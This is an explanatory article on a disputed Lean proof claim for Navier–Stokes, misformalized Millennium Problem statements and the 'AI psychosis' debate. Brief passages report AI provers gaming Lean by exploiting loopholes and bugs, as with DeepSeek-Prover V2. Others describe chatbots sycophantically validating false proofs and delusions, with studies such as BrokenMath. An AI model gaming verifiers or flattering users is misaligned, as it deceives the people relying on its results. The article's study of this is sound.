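The command needs a procedure that returns "true" or "false". Whole numbers have one, because a computer can compare them digit by digit and stop. But Mathlib builds each real number out of an infinite sequence of fractions that get closer and closer together. A program could calculate e⁻² to three decimal places and confirm that it is less than 0.14, but no single program can do this for every pair of real numbers. If the two are equal, the program never finds a difference and never stops. Mathlib therefore treats the comparison of real numbers as having an answer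 without supplying a program to find it. The command has nothing to run, so Lean reports an error. As Olšák put it, the claim is "not in the competence of native_decide", unless someone first rebuilds the real numbers.

Snir Broshi, another forum member, posted a valid proof that takes three lines after the statement. The first is

`rw [show (-2 : ℝ) = (2 : ℕ) * -1 by norm_num, Real.exp_nat_mul]`

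This rewrites −2 as 2 × (−1) and applies a rule from Mathlib for the exponential of a multiple, which turns e⁻² into (e⁻¹)². The next line is

`grw [Real.exp_neg_one_lt_d9]`

Mathlib contains a proof that e⁻¹ is less than 0.3678794412. This line replaces e⁻¹ with that slightly larger number, which is allowed because squaring preserves the order of positive numbers. The last line, `norm_num`, then uses exact fractions to show that 0.3678794412², which is about 0.13534, is less than 0.14. The kernel checks every step, so the proof needs no extra axiom.

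Budden's line did no mathematical harm, because the inequality is true and easy to prove. But it is evidence of how he worked, since Lean would have flagged it the first time he ran the file.

The command is also weak evidence that an AI system wrote the code. In *Automated verification of native_decide*, a thread from the same week, GasStationManager (2025) named three AI systems known to produce proofs containing it, usually for small calculations. People may publish such proofs without noticing the command. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician who has worked on Erdős problems with Lean, told the forum that he had done so.

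On X, at least one person was very worried that Budden had used native_decide at all. Rute thought this was an overreaction, because the command has practical uses and sometimes works as a first step, and because Budden's code didn't compile at that point. Glazer called it "a yellow flag rather than a red flag", but thought the criticism was fair, since anyone who claims a Lean proof of a famous conjecture should meet the highest standards.

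Both of them have a point. The danger is real: in September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that a bug in Lean's compiled code let native_decide prove a contradiction, from which anything follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem. But Budden's line couldn't trigger any such bug, because Lean rejected it before there was anything to run.

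### A fluid in one dimension

The formal statement in ns-lite.lean had a much worse problem. A commenter on *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*, who believed they had found the right file, pointed out that the file's definition of a Navier–Stokes solution represented the physical quantities as maps from ℝ to ℝ. Such a map takes and returns a single real number, which is too little to describe a velocity in three-dimensional space.

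Suppose that the file described a fluid on a line, with time handled separately. The condition that the fluid is incompressible then says

∂u/∂x = 0,

so the velocity is the same at every point of the line and can depend only on time. Call it c(t). The situation is like water in a full pipe of constant width, where no part can move faster than the rest without squeezing the water ahead of it. The transport term u ∂u/∂x is now zero, and so is the friction term ν ∂²u/∂x². Without an outside force, all that is left of the first Navier–Stokes equation is

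dc/dt = −∂p/∂x.

On an infinite line, any nonzero constant speed gives the fluid infinite energy, which Clay's conditions forbid, so the fluid must be at rest. In a periodic box, the pressure must repeat from one box to the next and its slope is the same everywhere, so the slope must be zero and the fluid keeps its starting speed forever. In both cases, the proof of regularity takes a few lines, and the transport term, which causes most of the difficulty in three dimensions, is zero.

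Dropping incompressibility wouldn't have rescued the file. If the pressure goes as well, what remains is Burgers' equation,

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x².

This does have a nonlinear term, but mathematicians found an explicit formula for its solutions around 1950, and with friction they stay smooth.

More charitably, a map from ℝ to ℝ could represent a summary of the flow at each moment, such as its total energy or highest speed. Mathematicians often reduce a hard equation to an inequality for a single quantity that changes over time. But they have to prove that the inequality holds for every solution of the full equations, and a definition that contains only the summary leaves out those solutions. Nobody reported that the file connected such a summary to the full equations.

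People have also used incompressibility as a quick test of other claims. *Trudging through nonsense*, a critique of a Navier–Stokes proof claimed by the company Prothean Systems, points out that one of the company's demonstrations squeezed everything into a single point, which no incompressible fluid can do.

### Highest speed or total energy

Rute tentatively objected that, in the file that compiled, Budden had used "the sup norm when he meant to use the L2 norm". The sup norm measures something by its largest value, while the L2 norm takes the square root of the sum of the squares. Rute didn't say whether Budden was measuring the velocity at a single point or the whole flow, which affects how serious the mistake would be.

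For a single arrow, the mistake is a well-known trap in Mathlib. If a user writes a velocity as a plain list of three numbers, Mathlib measures its length by the largest component. The arrow (3, 4, 0) then has length 4 instead of 5, the length given by Pythagoras' theorem. To get the ordinary length, the user has to choose a different type of vector. This error makes exact formulas wrong, including the energy identity, but the two lengths never differ by more than a factor of √3, about 1.73, so a speed that is finite by one measure is also finite by the other. Budden could have fixed such an error without a new idea.

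Budden may have run into this part of Mathlib. Wieser noticed that some of Budden's later errors came from a recent change to WithLp, the component that gives a list of numbers its ordinary length.

Applied to the whole flow, the mistake would invalidate the proof. The maximum norm is then the highest speed anywhere in the fluid, while the L2 norm reflects only the fluid's energy, which stays bounded even if a shrinking ball of fluid speeds up without limit. Treating a bound on the energy as a bound on the highest speed therefore assumes the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem.

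Nor can the energy argument simply be redone for the highest speed. Take the dot product of the velocity with the first Navier–Stokes equation, with no outside force:

∂/∂t (½|u|²) + u·∇(½|u|²) = ν u·Δu − u·∇p.

Now look at the point where the fluid is moving fastest. The speed has a maximum there, so its gradient is zero and the transport term vanishes. Friction can only slow the fluid down at that point, because

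u·Δu = Δ(½|u|²) − |∇u|²,

and neither part of the right side can be positive at a maximum. That leaves −u·∇p, the push from the pressure. If the pressure falls in the direction of the flow, the fastest fluid gets faster still.

The pressure's push cancels when the energy calculation adds it up over all of space, but not at a single point, where the pressure depends on the motion of the entire fluid. If the equations had no pressure term, the highest speed could never rise and regularity would follow. A proof that uses the maximum norm therefore has to control the pressure, which is a large part of why the three-dimensional problem is hard.

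By September 2026, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* had constructed a fluid flow, driven by an outside force, whose speed grows without limit in finite time while its kinetic energy stays below a fixed bound.

### Glazer's help and Budden's complaint about Mathlib

Rute credited the improvement in Budden's code to coaching from Glazer. Little of their exchange is on record, but Glazer did advise Budden to make the code run in Lean's web editor. Anyone can paste a file into that editor and see the errors without installing anything, so Budden and his critics would have seen the same output. Glazer also favored using an existing formal statement of the problem as the target, but that statement turned out to be faulty.

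Glazer wanted to make this kind of help routine. As Rute described the idea in December, each famous open problem would have its own file for the web editor. If someone claimed a solution, others could immediately show them that it didn't compile, changed the theorem, or relied on extra axioms. Rute worried that this catered too much to people who couldn't run Lean properly on their own computers. Glazer replied that it would also help serious mathematicians, such as a referee judging a paper whose authors have left one technical lemma to Lean.

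The web editor became one of Budden's main complaints. According to Rute, he said that his own version of Lean was incompatible with the one on the web, even though both were version 4. This can easily happen because Mathlib's maintainers change its definitions all the time, and a file that compiles with one month's version may fail with the next. Wieser concluded from the errors that the two versions were probably more than one release apart.

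Lean users normally avoid this by sharing a whole project, which records the exact versions it needs. Rute thought that this "would have helped a lot". Budden posted single files and never explained how he had installed Lean or which version he had. Rute also doubted that anyone would be willing to help Budden, given his behavior.

By January 5 Budden was blaming Mathlib itself. Wieser took the complaint to mean that Lean made it too hard "to get away with writing nonsense". Olšák was more sympathetic, writing that it was "easy to make fun" but that Lean was far less convenient for differential equations than computer algebra systems. Still, Olšák would have expected a system clever enough to solve a Millennium problem to cope with that too.

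Budden's complaint had independent support. Two days earlier, Tomas Skrivan, a forum member writing a formal version of the Clay problem, had decided to leave out the partial results in Fefferman's description. Skrivan thought stating them might require Sobolev spaces, which measure the size of a function together with its derivatives. Specialists in fluid equations use these spaces constantly, but Mathlib didn't have them yet. Someone with a correct proof on paper could easily have spent months building such tools before getting to the theorem.

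But Mathlib's gaps can explain only why there was no Lean proof, not why there was no paper. Mathematicians had published proofs about fluids for a century without Lean, and Budden's $10,000 bet required a paper, not a Lean file. If he had a complete argument in December, he could have posted it in ordinary mathematical language and left the formal version for later. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company released a written proof and a Lean version of it together. OpenAI had much more capable models by then, so its release is weak evidence of what one person could have done in two weeks with the tools of December 2025, but it does show that it was possible to prove something about these equations in Lean.

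### Whether to answer at all

Buzzard wrote that he rejected the claim on day 1, from the first file, because Budden had offered code that didn't compile "as evidence that he was onto something". Kontorovich didn't examine the claim and wrote that he refused to engage with such things on Twitter. Skrivan wondered why people took Budden more seriously than anyone else who asks a chatbot to solve a famous problem. Nobody in the thread defended the proof.

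These verdicts differ from the usual refutation of a famous proof, in which an expert finds the false step. The experts had no complete argument to refute, but they were right to reject the claim because Budden had offered the Lean code as his evidence. Once it failed, readers had only his announcement that he had solved a Millennium problem, and such announcements are almost always wrong. The failure alone didn't show that the mathematics was wrong, since most correct proofs have never been put into Lean and a good file can fail because of a version mismatch.

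Mathematicians disagreed about what to do next. The best reason for ignoring such claims is that a chatbot can produce a long technical document in minutes, while a specialist may need days to find the error in it. The specialist's answer may also change nothing. In the December thread, Buzzard, speaking generally and without naming Budden, said that more guidance would be wasted on cranks because "they're just going to believe the LLM, which has been taught to be sycophantic". On January 3 Buzzard also gave the forum a simple rule, that without Lean code there was no story.

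Eric Vergo thought the community had handled the matter well by more or less following this rule. People had asked for files, and when Budden posted some, they pointed out the obvious flaws on X. But he warned that some problems don't go away just because everyone hopes they will, and he expected the number of such claims to cause trouble even with better checking tools.

Rute had a different reason for not ignoring outsiders. As a mathematician, Rute had twice seen complete outsiders solve problems close to Rute's field. Their proofs were unreadable, but specialists worked through them and eventually confirmed them. Both theorems were fairly obscure, which made the claims easier to take seriously than a claim to have solved a Millennium problem. Rute expected that cranks would not listen to reason but that other outsiders would if given clear instructions.

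Patrick Stevens suggested that critics could do this easily by asking people to paste the text of "Did you prove it?", an existing Lean community web page, into their chatbot. He suspected that GPT-5.2 would then detect that real work remained. The idea is good because it uses the chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever it is given, but nobody reported trying it on Budden's proof.

None of this would help the public, who heard about the claim from social media and possibly from the press. Artie Khovanov proposed that mathematicians brief journalists off the record and tell them bluntly what such claims usually amount to. Journalists would then have an informed reason to doubt the claims, and no academic would have to attack a named person in public, which Khovanov thought academic norms discouraged.

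An off-the-record briefing is better than silence for a journalist who is already writing a story. Kontorovich's policy of ignoring requests works only if every other expert does the same and the journalist gives up. Otherwise the story goes ahead with whoever did answer, perhaps only the person making the claim. But readers cannot see who gave an off-the-record briefing or check the reasons. A short public note listing each of Budden's files and the first serious error in it would have avoided that problem. Rute's summary of January 3 came close, but it appeared two weeks after the announcement, in a forum section for new members.

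## January 2026: the formal statement Budden planned to prove was itself wrong

On the evening of January 2, Tomas Skrivan reported in Freeman's thread that Budden claimed to be using an existing formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem as the theorem he planned to prove. The statement came from a public repository called LeanMillenniumPrizeProblems. Skrivan doubted it and looked it up. Within four hours, he and Mirek Olšák had shown that the statement was false for reasons unrelated to fluids, so even someone with a correct solution to the Clay problem could not have proved it.

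### Where the statement came from

The repository belongs to LeanDojo, a group that applies machine learning to theorem proving. Robert Joseph George, who posts on the Lean forum as Robert Joseph, wrote it with Anima Anandkumar. They released it in March 2025 with statements of all seven Millennium problems but no solutions.

An early description of LeanDojo's *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems in Lean4* warned that its author was not a mathematician and asked readers to report mistakes. It also gave the Navier–Stokes statement for all of space five stars out of five and the label "Complete". The stars were meant to show whether all the necessary definitions were present, not whether they were correct, but someone looking for a ready-made statement to prove could easily miss the difference. Glazer, who had been recommending the repository while warning on X that it needed more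 scrutiny, called the rating "quite irresponsible".

Skrivan remembered the code as mostly AI-generated. The description lists GitHub Copilot, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the project's tools, but doesn't specify how much of the Navier–Stokes file Copilot generated. According to the description, the author also asked friends who work on differential equations to verify that part.

Forum members had criticized the statement as soon as it came out. Joseph (2025), in *Formalization of the Millennium Prize Problems*, announced the project on March 17, and within two hours Kim Morrison had found a serious mistake. The first version said that a given flow either stays smooth or breaks down, whereas the Clay problem is about all flows. Joseph replaced it with this:

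`(∀ problem : MillenniumProblem, ExistenceOfSmoothSolution problem) ∨`
`(∃ problem : MillenniumProblem, BreakdownOfSmoothSolution problem)`

Here ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", and ∨ means "or". A "problem" is one set of data, such as a starting velocity and a viscosity. The statement therefore means that either every set of data has a smooth solution that lasts forever, or some set of data leads to a breakdown.

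The next step was to check what "existence" and "breakdown" meant in the code. On March 18, 2025, Skrivan pointed out that anyone could "claim $1M by setting domain to an empty set". Joseph asked how best to fix this, but nobody in the thread answered. The fault was still there more than nine months later, when Budden said he was using the formal statement.

### A lifetime that had to be infinite

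In the repository, a smooth solution is a structure, which in Lean is a package of named fields, rather like a form with blanks to fill in. The fields include the velocity, the pressure, a set of points in space and time called the domain, and a number T, the solution's lifetime. The definition of existence was

`∃ sol : SmoothSolution problem.nse, sol.T = (⊤ : WithTop ℝ)`

This is meant to state that a smooth solution with an infinite lifetime exists. The symbol ⊤ stands for infinity, and WithTop ℝ is the set of real numbers with infinity added. But the structure declared T to be an ordinary real number. To compare T with ⊤, Lean converts T into an element of the larger set, but the converted number is still finite, so the equation can never hold.

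A fluid at rest with no force acting on it stays at rest, and therefore smooth, forever. But the repository's definition requires a solution's lifetime to be a real number, and no real number equals ⊤ (infinity). Under that definition, even this fluid has no smooth solution.

Skrivan noticed the error while on a phone and couldn't write the proof. Olšák posted one 75 minutes after Skrivan's message and confirmed that it compiled. The theorem is

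`theorem no_smooth_solution (problem : MillenniumProblem) :`
`¬ ExistenceOfSmoothSolution problem`

where ¬ means "not". The proof assumes that a solution with an infinite lifetime exists and gives it a name:

`obtain ⟨sol, h⟩ := h`

After this line, h is the claim that the solution's lifetime equals infinity. The last line, `simp at h`, simplifies that claim using rules from Mathlib and reduces it to "false", which finishes the proof. Eric Wieser later suggested replacing the proof with a single word, `nofun`, which tells Lean that there is no possible case to consider.

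The theorem covers every set of data separately, and the fluid at rest is a counterexample. So the first half of the statement, about regularity, was false.

### A domain with nothing in it

The second half, that some starting data lead to a breakdown, should have been the harder one to refute. In the repository, a breakdown meant roughly a smooth solution with a finite lifetime that no other smooth solution from the same data outlasts. Refuting this half means showing that every smooth solution with a finite lifetime is outlasted by another from the same data. For the real equations, that would amount to proving regularity.

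The way the code defined the domain made the formal statement easy to prove. The code set the domain to all points whose time lies between zero and T, but only as a default value, which Lean lets the user replace. Nothing in the code required the domain to contain any points, so the user could replace the default with an empty set.

The Navier–Stokes equations had to hold only at points in the domain, as did the conditions that the fluid be incompressible and that its velocity and pressure be smooth. If the domain is empty, there is no point where any of these can fail, so they all hold.

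Olšák's second theorem, `no_breakdown`, takes any solution, copies it, and changes a few fields. The important ones are

`domain := ∅`
`T := sol.T + 1`
`momentum_equation := by simp`

The first line makes the domain empty, and the second adds one to the lifetime. The third proves the main Navier–Stokes equation by simplification, and three similar lines deal with incompressibility and smoothness. The fluid's motion hasn't changed, but the copy counts as a smooth solution that lasts longer than the original. So under the formal statement, neither the original nor any other solution breaks down.

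Both errors came from misunderstanding how Lean handles types and structures. The infinite lifetime made regularity impossible to prove, while the empty domain made solutions far too easy to find. Fixing only the first error would have allowed a trivial proof of regularity, a few lines long. If T could take the value ⊤, anyone could copy the starting velocity unchanged to all later times, empty the domain and enter an infinite lifetime, and this would count as a solution for every set of data.

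### Olšák's mock solution

Shortly after midnight, Olšák posted a file called MilleniumSolution.lean, which he described as a "full end-to-end Lean solution" of the Navier–Stokes problem. He told readers to forget Budden and invest in his own AI company, "if I had one".

Both halves of the repository's statement were false, so the file can only have been a disproof. It proved that smooth solutions do not always exist and that they never break down. As claims about fluids, these contradict each other, because a flow that never breaks down stays smooth. The theorem was valid for LeanDojo's definitions, but it showed that those definitions didn't describe the Navier–Stokes problem.

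Olšák said the next morning that this was mostly for fun, and that if Budden could brag about a Lean solution, "we can do the same but better". He had deliberately not labeled the file as a joke because he thought that should be obvious. Wieser created the public repository navier-stokes-misformalization for shortened versions of the proofs, and Olšák offered to add an explanation of the mistakes they exploited.

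Budden is not known to have used or noticed either error. Nobody in the thread reported finding the empty domain in his code, and his first public file had its own, one-dimensional definition of a solution. If he did intend to prove LeanDojo's statement, the errors meant that Lean could not have accepted a proof of it without an inconsistent axiom or a bug, however good the mathematics was.

### Why "or" is risky

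Even if both definitions had been correct, the statement would have been a poor target, because it joined the two possible answers with "or".

In classical logic, every claim is either true or false, so "P or not P" holds whatever P says, as in "there is life on Mars or there isn't." Lean's library includes this principle under the name Classical.em, and a proof that uses it depends only on the three standard axioms. If breakdown is defined as the negation of regularity, then "regularity or breakdown" has a one-line proof. Lean's command for listing axioms will show nothing unusual, and the proof will also pass comparator, the tool that checks a proof against a trusted statement.

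Mario Carneiro raised this in the March 2025 thread. Morrison agreed and said that a solver has to pick one side to win the prize. Johan Commelin proposed a rule that the proof "MUST(!!!)" begin with Or.inl or Or.inr, the labels Lean uses to prove the left or right side of an "or". The rule is sensible for a human reader, but Lean would not enforce it because it isn't part of the statement.

*Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, the repository's current description, explains that defining a new type of object that carries a label for the chosen answer also fails to build the rule into the statement. Classical logic lets the user construct such an object by cases, attaching the first label if regularity holds and the second otherwise. Lean accepts this even though nobody knows which label the object has. The only reliable remedy is to state each answer as a separate theorem.

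While writing a replacement, Skrivan found another complication in Clay's alternatives. Olšák asked whether it was easy to prove that breakdown was the negation of regularity. Skrivan didn't think so, because the official regularity statement sets the outside force to zero "for some reason" while the breakdown statement allows one. When Olšák asked whether it was at least clear that the two could not both be true, Skrivan answered, "Surprisingly, I'm not sure."

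Clay's wording allows statements A and C both to be true, since solutions might break down only under a suitable force. Fefferman's only explanation for accepting a proof of any one of four statements is that it gives solvers "reasonable leeway".

But A and C cannot both be false. If A is false, then at some viscosity there is an unforced flow that breaks down. Statement C permits a force of zero, so this flow is almost what it requires. The remaining gap is that C asks for a breakdown at every viscosity, not just one. A change of scale closes it. If u and p solve the unforced equations with viscosity ν, then for any positive number a,

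a·u(x, at) and a²·p(x, at)

solve them with viscosity aν, because every term in the first equation picks up the same factor, a². So if a flow breaks down in one fluid, a flow that starts a times as fast breaks down in a fluid that is a times as viscous.

"A or C" is therefore true, and proving it takes only logic and a little algebra. LeanDojo's repository now contains a compiled proof of this kind as a warning. The proof has no errors, missing steps or suspicious axioms, and it uses a faithful version of Clay's statements, but it doesn't show whether fluids break down.

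The two statements in LeanDojo's original version may have been closer to opposites than Clay's are. In March 2025, Joseph wrote that he had set the force to zero and would replace it with a general one. If that change reached the version Budden was using, the first statement required regularity under every permitted force, which is much stronger than Clay's statement A. OpenAI's forced blowup in September 2026 showed that this stronger claim is false.

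### The repairs

On January 3, Jason Rute suggested reporting the error to LeanDojo and writing a correct statement somewhere more official. He thought the report was important because the repository looked authoritative. Olšák was reluctant to file a report that made the problem sound small. They had found three flaws without looking at the deeper mathematics, and he feared that experts would have to rewrite the whole statement. Wieser thought a report would be useful anyway, and that afternoon Olšák posted a link to it, issue 4 in LeanDojo's repository.

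According to *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, LeanDojo closed the empty-domain loophole in April 2026, about 13 months after Skrivan first pointed it out. It removed the "or" statement in June after another report, put it back in July, and removed it again in September. The repository now has four separate Navier–Stokes statements, one for each of Clay's alternatives.

A broader review in September found mistakes in the formal statements of other problems too. P versus NP asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, but an encoding mistake in its file made every problem count as easily checked. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a question in geometry, was trivially true because the objects it described could have no points. Kevin Buzzard contributed the proof. LeanDojo now marks its Hodge and Yang–Mills statements as incomplete and asks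 that any change to a statement come with a test showing that the new version is not trivially true or false.

Rute's second suggestion was carried out much faster. By the late afternoon of January 3, Skrivan had posted a draft for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's public collection of unsolved problems stated in Lean. Yaël Dillies, one of its reviewers, encouraged him to submit it but warned that review might take a while. After Wieser quoted Clay's wording, Skrivan decided to write out the four statements separately. The submission, pull request 1457, was ready at 18:18, less than a day after Skrivan had raised LeanDojo's errors in Freeman's thread.

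Skrivan's draft had a serious hole of its own. It required the starting velocity to be smooth and to die away at large distances, but it forgot to require that the starting flow be incompressible. Consider the starting velocity

v₀(x) = x·e^(−|x|²),

which points outward from the origin in every direction. It is smooth and dies away quickly, but its divergence at the origin, the rate at which fluid flows out of a small region there, is 3. At every later time, the equations require a divergence of zero. A smooth flow cannot jump from 3 to 0 in an instant, so no smooth solution exists. The draft's breakdown theorem was therefore easy to prove and its regularity theorem was false.

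Nobody in the thread remarked on this. Skrivan had mentioned two other doubts. He was unsure whether his way of measuring derivatives matched the official one, but this makes no difference here because the two measures differ by at most a constant factor. He was also unsure whether the equations should hold at time zero or only afterward. This is easy to get wrong, because an ordinary derivative at time zero depends on times just before and just after it, and the problem doesn't specify the fluid's motion before time zero.

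By May 2026, Formal Conjectures had a version, apparently developed from Skrivan's, that fixed all of this. It follows Fefferman's official description nearly condition by condition. The starting flow must be incompressible, and the derivative at time zero is taken only forward in time. The new version limits how fast the force can vary in both space and time, while the draft had limited only its variation in space. In the periodic case, the pressure must repeat from box to box, as Clay's erratum requires. The new version has no field for a domain or a lifetime, so the equations must hold everywhere in space and at all times from zero onward.

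The file also includes small test theorems, for example that a constant flow has zero divergence. These can expose a faulty definition, but they don't prove that the main statements are right. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about the collection, reports that OpenAI used this statement, with only minor technical changes, for its Navier–Stokes proof in September.

### How much damage a loophole could do

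Skrivan worried that if Budden posted a file that did compile, the AI might have found "this simple hack" and slipped it in somewhere among a lot of plausible, complicated mathematics. He feared that this would give Lean a bad name.

Using LeanDojo's definitions, one could state a lemma that every starting flow has a smooth solution lasting until any chosen time T. To a mathematician this would look like the hard part of the problem, but with an empty domain it takes only a few lines to prove. If a chatbot placed the lemma among a thousand lines of correct but routine calculations, the final theorem would seem to be missing only a technical step about infinite time. Someone who trusted the chatbot might sincerely announce that the hard part was done.

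Eric Vergo thought such behavior was a predictable result of how developers train these systems. When they reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, a proof that exploits a loophole gets the same reward as a real one. In Rute's December thread, Niels Voss had recalled an earlier case. In April 2025, a reader found false proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI system for writing Lean proofs. The proofs exploited a bug in an old version of Lean, in which a failed search could mark a step as finished by inserting a hidden "sorry", which listing the axioms would have revealed.

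Rute was not worried about Budden, who he thought had no working proof in which to hide a loophole. He expected the Lean community to reduce any claimed proof of a Millennium problem to either interesting mathematics or "trivial broken Lean", and he did not expect any journal or prize committee to announce a solution before then. His greater concern was still "the little theorems".

Buzzard didn't think Lean's reputation was at much risk either. Many public repositories already contained supposed Lean proofs of nonsense, and the community had never endorsed LeanDojo's statements.

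The LeanDojo case mostly supports Rute, since volunteers showed that the statement was wrong within one evening once someone claimed to be proving it. But the same expert had reported the same loophole in March 2025, when nobody was claiming a solution, and it had stayed in place. Public attention got the error taken seriously, so Rute's confidence depends on attention that most formal statements never get. Even attention isn't always enough, as Skrivan's draft had a hole despite several experts discussing it within minutes of its appearance.

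Good evidence also supports Rute's concern about lesser theorems. By late 2026, the maintainers of Formal Conjectures had corrected 291 misformalizations, even though people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. Dillies told the forum in January that he had approved wrong statements himself "just last week". When the maintainers audited a fixed set of 100 statements, mostly about solved problems and simple test cases, they found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven were still valid problems of at least equal difficulty, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended.

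The maintainers now run automatic provers on the whole collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs, and *Formal Conjectures* reports that the results mostly expose errors in the statements. This would have worked well on LeanDojo's file, where a single simplification command refuted regularity. It works less well when the misstated problem is still hard to prove or disprove. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI prover, to prove Erdős Problem 124 as stated in the collection. The statement turned out to include an unintended extra assumption, though the proof did not use it.

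## The "AI psychosis" label and other explanations

The faults in Budden's code don't explain why an experienced engineer announced a proof that nobody has seen. One podcaster said that ChatGPT had convinced Budden of something false, and called this psychosis. Olšák reported that many people believed Budden wanted publicity for his company. The known facts also fit ordinary overconfidence, or a sincere bet that models would improve fast enough to finish the proof in time.

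### Who applied the label

The podcaster is apparently Nate B. Jones, who hosts a daily show about AI strategy. The transcript on Learning Library doesn't name its speaker, but it covers the same points as Jones's (2026) episode *If This Can Happen to an Ex-DeepMind Leader*. The speaker refers to the weekend of December 20 as past and to 2026 as next year, so he probably recorded it in the last days of December 2025. Others may have said the same on X.

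Jones called Budden "perhaps the most prominent recent example" of psychosis induced by a large language model. His evidence was that Budden's prompts asked for agreement and that people who knew more mathematics had rejected the work. He also treated siding with the AI against nearly all of one's peers as a symptom in itself.

Jones said that everyone who had looked at the work was convinced Budden had this condition, but he named none of them. Nobody in Freeman's thread on the Lean forum used the word "psychosis". Skrivan wrote that Budden sounded "like any other crank", and Matthew Coke said that people who attempt a problem of this size can "fall for delusions", without applying this to Budden. In Learning Library's machine-generated summary of the video, expert mathematicians "diagnose" Budden, which goes further than what Jones said. No mathematician is known to have done this, and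 a mathematician's diagnosis would carry no medical weight.

Jones mentioned no clinical training and no contact with Budden. He also used the word "psychosis" loosely. It means losing touch with reality, typically through delusions, hallucinations or disordered thinking. Jones said he could count about a dozen people who were "perhaps not in full LLM induced psychosis" but could no longer tell their own expertise from ChatGPT's, which is misplaced confidence.

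The American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to offer a professional opinion on public figures they have not examined. The rule doesn't bind podcasters, but the reason for it applies to them too, because public posts are a small and unrepresentative sample of anyone's behavior.

Budden does not post in the Lean thread, and nobody there quotes him responding to the "AI psychosis" label. If he did respond, it was probably on X.

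### Where the term came from

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, raised the idea in a 2023 editorial in Schizophrenia Bulletin. As PsyPost summarizes it, he argued that a chatbot seems alive even though the user knows it is a machine, and that this conflict could trigger psychosis in people already prone to it, especially if the chatbot confirms far-fetched ideas. He had no verified cases, so he illustrated the idea with invented ones. One patient believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot. Another claimed to have worked out a plan with ChatGPT to save the climate, which resembles the supposed scientific breakthroughs that users later reported.

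Østergaard proposed the hypothesis in his first editorial, and the phrase "AI psychosis" spread through press reports in 2025. That August he published a second editorial, about the cases that had begun to appear. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him as "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions in vulnerable people, but he called his opinion "quite uninteresting" until someone tested it.

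The term still has no official clinical standing. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a provisional name that matches no existing diagnosis, and notes that the reported cases mostly involve delusions, with far fewer hallucinations or thought disorders. Psychiatrists who use the term usually add a similar warning. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) calls it a descriptive label and makes no causal claims, and *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) treats it as an unvalidated working idea.

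### What psychiatrists accept and dispute

Psychiatrists broadly agree that chatbots often validate delusional statements and that some people have become seriously ill while using them heavily. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a Danish review of psychiatric notes that found 38 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

Showing that the chatbot was the cause is much harder. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* asks whether chatbots drive people crazy or merely catch the attention of people who were "crazy already". In the first published clinical case, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could talk to her dead brother, and her chat logs showed the chatbot encouraging her. But she had been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute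 to psychosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, and that the heavy use then makes the illness worse.

How often this happens is also unknown. OpenAI reported that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people. But many people have these illnesses anyway, and the figure doesn't distinguish users whom the chatbot harmed from those who were already ill.

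Psychiatrists disagree about whether "AI psychosis" is new. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long incorporated books, films, music and new technology into their delusions. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, hypothesize that a radio or a satellite could only be the subject of a delusion, while a chatbot helps to build one by replying to each new idea. They leave open whether this is a new mechanism or a stronger form of an old one.

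The literature on AI psychosis is also mostly theoretical. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, from August 2026, found seven articles on the subject, six of them conceptual.

Augustin and colleagues suggest that in people with no history of mental illness, the relevant weaknesses may have more in common with confirmation bias, social influence or "overvalued ideation" than with psychotic illness. An overvalued idea falls short of a delusion, but the person holds it much more strongly than the evidence warrants. On this view, psychosis could be the wrong word for the result even if a chatbot did mislead Budden.

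### How agreement passes for confirmation

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-developed account of the mechanism, which it describes as a loop between the user and the chatbot. The user states a belief, and the chatbot agrees and adds detail. The user then returns with more confidence and states the belief more strongly. Since the chatbot's next reply depends on everything already in the conversation, it starts from the stronger version. The paper's co-authors include the psychiatrist Matthew Nour, who also works for Microsoft AI, and Murray Shanahan and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind.

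Chatbots tend to agree with users partly because of how they are trained. Companies ask people to rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to give more answers like the ones those people preferred. People tend to like being told they are right, so the ratings reward agreement as well as accuracy. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research in which leading models validated users 50% more often than other people did.

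Mathematics makes the problem worse in some ways. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have a new way to control the speed of a fluid. The chatbot can name the method, write out definitions and derive several correct formulas. The result looks like a proof, and most of it may be right. If one of its 100 steps is false, a reader who checks ten at random has a 90% chance of missing it. Most people would notice something odd about a message from a spirit, but an outsider may be unable to tell a routine step in a proof from the one that the whole argument depends on.

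In October 2025, researchers released BrokenMath, a benchmark that tests models for sycophancy by asking them to prove false theorems. A sycophantic model writes a "proof" instead of pointing out that the theorem is false.

Dohnány and colleagues simulated their loop using two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a user with a chosen level of paranoia. The other played a chatbot instructed to take one of six attitudes, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. The two exchanged ten turns about a worrying event at work. Across 300 of these conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

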